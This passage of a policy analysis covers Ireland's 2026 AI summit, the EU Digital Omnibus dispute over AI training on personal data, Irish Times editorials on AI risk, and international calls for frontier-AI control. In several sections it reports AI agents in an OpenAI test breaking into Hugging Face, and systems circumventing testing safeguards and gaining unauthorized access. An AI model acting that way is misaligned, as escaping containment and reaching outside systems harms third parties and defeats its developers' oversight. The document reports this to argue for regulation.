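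Governments that don't share Ireland's dependence on these companies' taxes also court AI executives. During the 2023 British AI summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage, and nobody attributed this to Musk's share of British corporation tax. AI executives are invited almost anywhere because they are famous and have money to invest. To show that Ireland's dependence made a difference, Carolan would need to identify something Ireland did for the companies that a less dependent country would not have done.

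### Ireland and the Digital Omnibus

The most likely place to find it is in the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, which Ireland was chairing while it hosted the companies, as Carolan had pointed out. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission proposed this package in November 2025 to amend the GDPR, cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act, and promoted it as saving €5 billion by 2029.

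By the time of the summit, the package had split in two. The amendments to the AI Act had entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. By 27 July, Ireland had held the presidency for less than four weeks, so earlier presidencies must have chaired most of the negotiation over the amendments.

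The other part, on data protection, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents, was still under negotiation. Carolan said the talks were in their "final stages", but this was slightly premature because the member states had not yet agreed on their own position and would then have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

The main dispute was over a clause on AI and personal data. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use someone's data. Another basis, "legitimate interest", allows a company to use the data without asking if its reasons outweigh the person's rights. Companies can already try to justify AI training this way, but they have to make the case for each use. The clause would make it much easier to rely on legitimate interest for AI.

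| Date | What happened to the AI clause |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Commission included it in its proposal |
| June 2026 | Member states took it out of the main text |
| 21 September 2026 | The privacy group noyb publicised a leaked Irish draft that put it back |
| 14 October 2026 | The summit took place in Dublin |
| 21 October 2026 | Member states agreed on a position that included it |

According to noyb's *AI: EU Member States plan “digital expropriation”* (2026), the draft would cover data entered decades ago and people who had never been customers of an AI company. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, said the draft went further than the Commission's proposal. He concluded in The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) that Ireland could not be trusted as an "honest broker", the neutral role EU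 governments expect of a presidency.

Executives from several of the companies that stood to gain from the clause were on stage in Dublin a week before the member states approved it. Carolan reported that at least three European Commissioners and an undisclosed number of European officials were due to attend, and that the EU's network of digital diplomats was to meet in the city the next day. The executives therefore had a good opportunity to talk to people involved in the negotiations. But the Irish draft leaked more than three weeks before the summit, so the summit cannot have been the reason Ireland restored the clause.

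Ireland was also not alone in wanting looser rules for AI. noyb published a German proposal to liberalise them and said that many member states informally agreed. Ireland has little more than 1% of the EU's population and could not have pushed the clause through alone, since a Council majority normally needs 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population. Another country holding the Council presidency might have left the clause out of the draft, or Germany might have persuaded whichever country held it to put the clause back.

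### The position of 21 October

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) described the agreement as a simplification. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that Helen McEntee, the Irish foreign minister, said it would streamline the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights".

Privacy campaigners disagreed. In noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026), its founder, Max Schrems, called the text the biggest gift member states had ever made to large American technology companies. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), a report on the German site netzpolitik.org, also concluded that the governments wanted to weaken data protection and release personal data for AI training.

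Schrems's claim that companies could use old data "with almost no limits" is probably too strong. A legal basis is only one of the GDPR's requirements, and noyb itself notes that the text refers to people's right to object in certain cases. It argues that this right already exists, so mentioning it adds no protection. That is a good argument against calling the reference a new safeguard, but the existing right still limits how companies can use the data.

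The companies got only part of what they wanted. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to change that definition, which determines what the law covers. Before Ireland took the chair, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv had complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package was moving in completely the wrong direction. An Irish presidency working only for the industry would have tried to reverse more than the AI clause.

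The agreement gave Ireland a mandate to negotiate with the Parliament, the Dutch government told Dutch members of parliament on 2 November in *Raadscompromis Omnibus Digitaal oktober 2026* (2026). The data part of the package was still a proposal, and the Parliament could still insist on changing or removing the AI clause.

### Should Ireland have stepped aside?

In July, more than 50 academics wrote to ask Ireland to give up its role in the EU's digital and corporate tax negotiations for the whole presidency. They cited the state's "questionable track record" in both areas, according to The Irish Times' *Government should not chair EU debates on tech policy, academics say* (2026). They also pointed out that Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X had all chosen Ireland for their EU headquarters, according to Népszava's *Kemény hangú levelet írtak tudósok az ír EU-elnökségnek*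 (2026).

Benedetta Brevini, a professor at KU Leuven who signed it, feared "state capture", in which companies gain so much power over a government that it stops acting for its citizens. She spoke at a protest in Brussels around the start of October, outside Google's reception celebrating the Irish presidency. A photo caption in *Ireland’s relationship with Big Tech is a bad case of Stockholm syndrome* (Drea, 2026) identifies Michael McGrath, Ireland's member of the Commission, as a guest. McGrath's responsibilities include data protection, so his presence at a Google party during talks on the GDPR looks worse than anything Carolan described in Dublin. Still, his attendance is only evidence of access, and Commissioners are supposed to act independently of their home governments.

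The academics' standard would be hard to apply consistently. Germany would have to step aside on cars and France on farming, and most countries would be unable to chair talks on at least one important law. Ireland's case is more extreme because so few companies pay so much of its tax. But the EU already expects every chair to have interests, and relies on the other governments to notice when a chair is promoting its own.

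Barry Colfer, research director at the Institute of International and European Affairs in Dublin, told The Brussels Times that Irish officials take the honest broker role "really seriously". He said Ireland's position on digital rules was not unique and reflected a normal division of views in the EU. Germany's support for the AI clause is evidence for this. The presidency's spokesperson said it was working to cut burdens on business while upholding privacy, but declined to comment on whether it was an honest broker.

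### The case for promotion

Governments routinely use presidencies to promote their countries by bringing ministers to their regions, putting on concerts and showing off local food and design. By that standard, the dancing and the Heaney were ordinary hospitality, and a country with a large technology industry would naturally promote it too.

The day after Carolan's column, IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investment, set out its aims in The Irish Times' *Ireland can capture the AI dividend while mitigating the risks* (2026), though there is no sign that it meant this as a reply. It said its role was to help the 1,800 multinationals already in the country expand and to attract the next generation of AI investment. The newspaper illustrated the article with Anthropic, which had announced 200 Irish jobs in March.

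Two hundred jobs are worth having, though Meta and its contractor Covalen were cutting about five times as many in Ireland the same year. The agency's case is strongest over a longer period, because Ireland became rich partly by persuading American companies to come. Someone who accepts Carolan's account of the handcuffs should also accept that Ireland profits from them. Irish voters might choose to keep that arrangement, but people elsewhere in the EU, who would live under the same data rules, don't share in the tax revenue.

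### Evidence of undue influence

Promotion and undue influence can look the same to someone attending the summit, so the useful evidence is in documents, and the best ones to start with are the drafts of the AI clause. If they show that Ireland restored the clause because Germany and others had asked for it in writing, Ireland was doing its job as chair. Carolan's argument would be much stronger if the wording came from a company's proposal, or if Ireland added provisions that no government had requested.

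If the Irish government has supported the clause since the Commission proposed it, it may simply believe in the clause. A change of position soon after meetings with Google or Microsoft would be more suspicious, particularly if officials could not give another reason for it.

Journalists can request correspondence about the summit under Irish freedom of information law. It could show how companies got their speaking slots, and whether any asked for changes to the programme or for private meetings with ministers.

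Irish law also requires companies to report three times a year on their lobbying of ministers, special advisers and senior civil servants. Each entry in the public register must give the subject and the result the company wanted, but not the minister's reply. Companies have until 21 January 2027 to file their returns for September to December 2026, the period that includes the leaked draft and the summit.

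## The Irish Times editorial on who controls AI

On the day of the summit, The Irish Times published an editorial headlined "who controls the machines?" Its summary line calls the questions raised by AI's acceleration "real, serious and potentially existential". In debates about AI, an existential risk is usually a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.

Neither line criticises the summit's speakers, cost or programme. The newspaper illustrated the editorial with a photograph of Henna Virkkunen giving the opening address, and tagged it with subjects including Micheál Martin, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The editorial seems to use the summit to raise a larger question rather than to criticise the event itself.

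The Irish Times makes no demand of governments in the headline or summary line, but it had made one four weeks earlier. In the summary line of its 17 September editorial, headlined "time for a pause", the newspaper called for international agreement on regulation because the industry "cannot set its own rules" (The Irish Times, 2026).

"Who controls the machines?" could be a question about which people decide what AI does, and the unions, the protesters and Liz Carolan had all asked some version of that. It could also be about whether anybody can keep a capable AI system within its developer's limits, a question that had become much less theoretical over the summer.

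### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident fell far short of threatening humanity. It is good evidence that a leading developer failed to contain its own systems during a test, but weaker evidence about whether developers could contain more capable systems if they took more care.

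### Warnings from the summit stage

Two of the summit's most prominent speakers raised the subject themselves. The Irish Times reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who spoke of "early warning shots", was concerned about harm, and that Virkkunen was concerned about trust in the technology.

Reducing harm is different from keeping the public's trust. A company that kept quiet about a break-in would protect that trust, but the danger would remain. Publishing every failure might reduce trust but make people safer. Virkkunen's remark was close to the Irish government's case for safety, which treated safety mostly as a condition for wider use of AI. But she had also said that the Commission would keep seeking an international agreement.

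These remarks count against any claim that the organisers kept the dangers of AI off the stage. But a warning shot is only useful if laboratories like the one Hassabis runs change what they do in response. No academic or civil society group had a speaking slot in which to ask him what Google would do differently.

### The newspaper's earlier editorials

The newspaper's call for a pause in September followed an earlier one. On 31 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, The Irish Times (2023) endorsed an open letter that asked developers to stop creating "giant" AI systems for six months. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among its thousand or so signatories, who wanted governments to step in if researchers would not stop voluntarily. The editorial said they were right, because an industry "driven solely by commercial imperatives" could not be trusted to regulate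 itself. No such pause followed, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

In November 2023, after the Bletchley Park summit, The Irish Times (2023) described challenges ranging "from the urgent to the existential". The urgent ones included fake material in election campaigns and the loss of millions of jobs. For the existential ones, it cited experts' warnings that AI without adequate safeguards could threaten the future of humankind, and said these "must be taken seriously". It mentioned the calls for a pause but did not repeat its own.

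The November editorial also questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings, noting that some critics thought companies such as Google and Microsoft were exaggerating safety issues to keep out new competitors. It concluded that international co-operation was essential whatever anyone's motives were. It is sensible to treat Hassabis's remark the same way, since Hugging Face's systems were broken into whether or not he has commercial reasons to talk about danger.

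By 2025 the newspaper was writing mainly about Ireland's readiness for AI. In June, when the new Oireachtas committee on AI first met, The Irish Times (2025) raised concerns about jobs in transport, customer support, software and law. It also raised concerns about the Leaving Certificate, the final school exam, which was giving more weight to project work just as chatbots became able to produce it. It added that Irish regulators had struggled for a decade with American technology companies that were "not slow to wield their considerable political influence".

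In August 2025, The Irish Times (2025) complained that the Oireachtas had been slow to give AI sustained attention. The chair of its AI committee, Malcolm Byrne of Fianna Fáil, the Taoiseach's party, wanted Ireland to become "the AI island". He said he would be disappointed if an AI office and an AI observatory were not working by 2026, and he welcomed the government's plan for a summit. The newspaper agreed that the work was urgent but wrote that preparing the state would take "far more than offices, observatories and summits".

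This is the closest these editorials come to criticising the Dublin summit, and it was published 14 months beforehand, when the summit was only a plan. It objected that a summit would not be enough, which is milder than Carolan's complaint that this one was mostly branding. On Byrne's two tests, the office got its board in August 2026, but the observatory still seems to be only a recommendation from his committee.

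The editorial was dismissive of extreme dangers, listing "science-fiction visions of superintelligent machines destroying the human race" among the sweeping and often speculative claims that it said complicated the debate. It said it was "an open question" whether the EU's detailed rules, the hands-off American policy or Britain's approach in between would prove most effective.

### What changed in 2026

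The newspaper had become much less neutral about regulation by April 2026. Anthropic had just given a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. On 19 April The Irish Times (2026) called self-regulation "a dangerous myth" and said that a globally co-ordinated system of checks was essential. It compared AI companies to the banks that had campaigned for light regulation before the 2008 financial crisis, and added that many people believed the risks from AI were far greater.

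The comparison with banking is useful, but it is not only an argument for more rules. Ireland had a financial regulator before 2008, and the country's banks collapsed anyway because the regulator made too little use of its powers. Anyone who draws on that history should also ask whether the officials enforcing AI rules will have the expertise and nerve to confront large companies, which is the weakness the June 2025 editorial identified.

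Ten days later The Irish Times (2026) returned to Ireland's preparations and doubted that the government's response, including the new office to oversee regulation, was adequate. The government had listed 90 policy actions, and the newspaper told it to "get on with it".

The September and October editorials therefore continued a change that had started before the Hugging Face break-in. The newspaper had distrusted self-regulation since 2023, apart from the more neutral passage in August 2025. Its treatment of possible catastrophe changed more. It gave catastrophe as an example of speculation in August 2025, but included it in a "real" and "serious" set of questions by October 2026. This looks more like a return to its language of 2023 than a new position. The editorials are unsigned, so some of the variation may come from different writers.

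The newspaper's two main demands were that the Irish state move faster and that AI developers slow down. These are fairly compatible, because a state that is behind in its preparations has more reason to want extra time. But the editorial of 29 April noted that AI-related investment in data centres had helped the Irish economy grow faster than expected, and that demand from data centres had revived Intel, which employs 5,000 people at its plant in Leixlip, west of Dublin. Ireland could lose some of these gains if a pause really slowed the industry.

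### Doubts about the warnings

Two days after the editorial calling for a pause, The Irish Times printed a letter in *AI acceleration* (2026) from an unpersuaded reader, who objected that large language models are machines and not "some sort of disobedient animal that might go rogue".

The letter has a point that "rogue" can make the software sound like the culprit and the company like a bystander. But OpenAI was responsible for containing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whatever they are called, and it failed to do so. Machines can be dangerous even when they don't disobey, and thinking of the agents as machines strengthens the case for regulating their manufacturer, as it does with cars and aircraft.

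In the December column *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, O'Connell (2026) compared the warnings to a drunk shouting about the apocalypse. O'Connell complained that the people who issue them never seem able to name projects or companies that could be shut down, or individuals who could face sanctions. This is a fair criticism of many public statements about AI, including the one Martin signed in September, which names no company. It is less fair to people worried by the Hugging Face break-in, who can point to a particular company and test.

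At the time of O'Connell's column, the latest alarm came from a coalition of technology companies that wanted everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. That is an odd example of a vague warning, because it includes a specific task for governments and companies.

The newspaper also has a financial interest in how governments regulate AI. On the day of the summit, its editor, Ruadhán Mac Cormaic, told a conference on ethics and media copyright that large language models had "hoovered up areas of the internet" without asking permission, according to The Irish Times' *Europe at ‘critical moment’ to regulate AI* (2026). Publishers want AI companies to pay for the work they use. This interest may make the newspaper more likely to distrust the industry, but it is a weak reason to dismiss what it writes about safety. Paying publishers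 would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, and the newspaper has no obvious reason to benefit from calling the dangers existential.

### Martin's support for international oversight

Martin had endorsed a form of international control in September, the month before the editorial appeared, when he signed a joint statement by political leaders. NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026), reporting from the UN General Assembly in New York, called the statement a UN resolution, but the General Assembly did not adopt it and it is not binding.

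The text appears on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. The call had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, and remained open to others. The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They did not name an incident, but the description fits the attack on Hugging Face.

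The statement makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they release a model and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should co-ordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help to verify compliance and call countries together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

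The newspaper had also demanded international agreement, four days before the statement came out. However, the statement does not call for a pause, and some of its wording is weak. It asks companies for "mandatory" testing, but a company can always drop a requirement it sets for itself. Only a government or an international body with legal powers could make testing mandatory, and the leaders undertook only to "explore" creating such an institution.

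Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, that the United States and China had not signed the September statement. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The new statement asked for more than Bletchley did, including outside evaluators and verification, but it lacked the signatures of the two countries where most of the leading developers work. An institution would have little to verify if it could not inspect American or Chinese laboratories.

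Martin's signature also fits awkwardly with the summit he opened three weeks later, whose theme was European competitiveness. Wanting both investment and oversight is not contradictory, but the government could have used the summit, which several of the companies concerned attended, to press for the September statement's requests. It launched the Dublin Declaration there instead.

### The new Cabinet committee

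Martin's domestic response was a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. He was due to bring the plan to ministers on 13 October, the day before the summit, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026).

Who chairs the committee may matter more than its title. The enterprise minister, Peter Burke, is responsible both for attracting technology companies and for much of the work of applying the EU's AI rules to them. When these aims conflict, a committee chaired by the Taoiseach can bring in ministers who are not responsible for attracting investment, such as the ministers for health or education. But it could also give the enterprise department's view more authority.

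The committee's early decisions would show which of these happened, but little about them is public. The Irish Times reported that ministers were to discuss the government's paper on AI in public services at a Cabinet committee meeting on Monday 16 November, but it is unclear whether that was the new committee. If it was, the committee began with how the government could use AI rather than how to control it.

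### What Ireland can control through EU law

Ireland has most control over how people and organisations use AI within its borders. That control is worth having because AI is already widely used there. According to NewsIreland.EU, Microsoft, which sells AI, estimated in September that 49.9% of working-age people in Ireland used it, the highest rate in Europe and the third highest in the world.

The main law is the EU's AI Act, which sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps choose job applicants or decide who gets credit. Each member state has to enforce these rules. In August the Irish government appointed a chairwoman and board for a national AI Office to co-ordinate enforcement, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

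The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so the new office will have to wait to begin some of its most important work. The delay gives the office time to hire staff who understand the technology, whom Irish regulators have often lacked. Until those duties apply, someone who loses a job opportunity because of faulty recruitment software cannot rely on them.

Ireland has unusual influence over personal data because so many technology companies have their European headquarters there. In August 2024 the Data Protection Commission went to the High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using those posts. So a small state can make a large American company change how it develops AI if EU law gives it the power and the regulator is willing to go to court. Data protection law is much less useful against an AI agent that escapes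 from a test.

The European Commission, not the member states, enforces the AI Act for the most powerful general-purpose models. This suits Ireland in some ways, because many developers would redesign a model to keep selling to a market of about 450 million people, but none would do so for a country of five and a half million. But Ireland gives up direct control and has to work through its vote in the Council and, until the end of December, its position as chair.

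Even the EU has limited power over what happens inside an American laboratory. The Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the European market. Developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but it is debatable how far these duties extend to a model never released in Europe. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so the Act may not cover it.

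Claude Mythos exposed the same problem, although no accident was involved. In April, officials from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre told an Oireachtas committee that they had reviewed Anthropic's published technical material and that the model appeared to significantly change how people find and fix security flaws. According to The Irish Times, no EU country's regulators had any wider engagement with the company. Anthropic said that because only about 40 technology companies could use the model, it did not have to go through the usual regulatory process.

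That explanation may be correct in law, and restricting a dangerous model is better than selling it to everyone. But Irish hospitals and banks run software with the kinds of flaws that Mythos could find, whether or not anyone in Ireland can use the model. A law that applies only when a model is sold in a country cannot fully protect that country from a model its developer doesn't sell there.

Ireland cannot close that gap alone, and the international institution in the September statement would probably need American and Chinese support to do so. Ireland could take a smaller step within the EU. The statement called for regional organisations to share reports of serious safety incidents, and the AI Act already requires some developers to send such reports to the Commission. As chair of the Council, Ireland could propose that the Commission pass them promptly to national cyber security centres,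 so that Irish officials would not have to rely only on what companies choose to publish.
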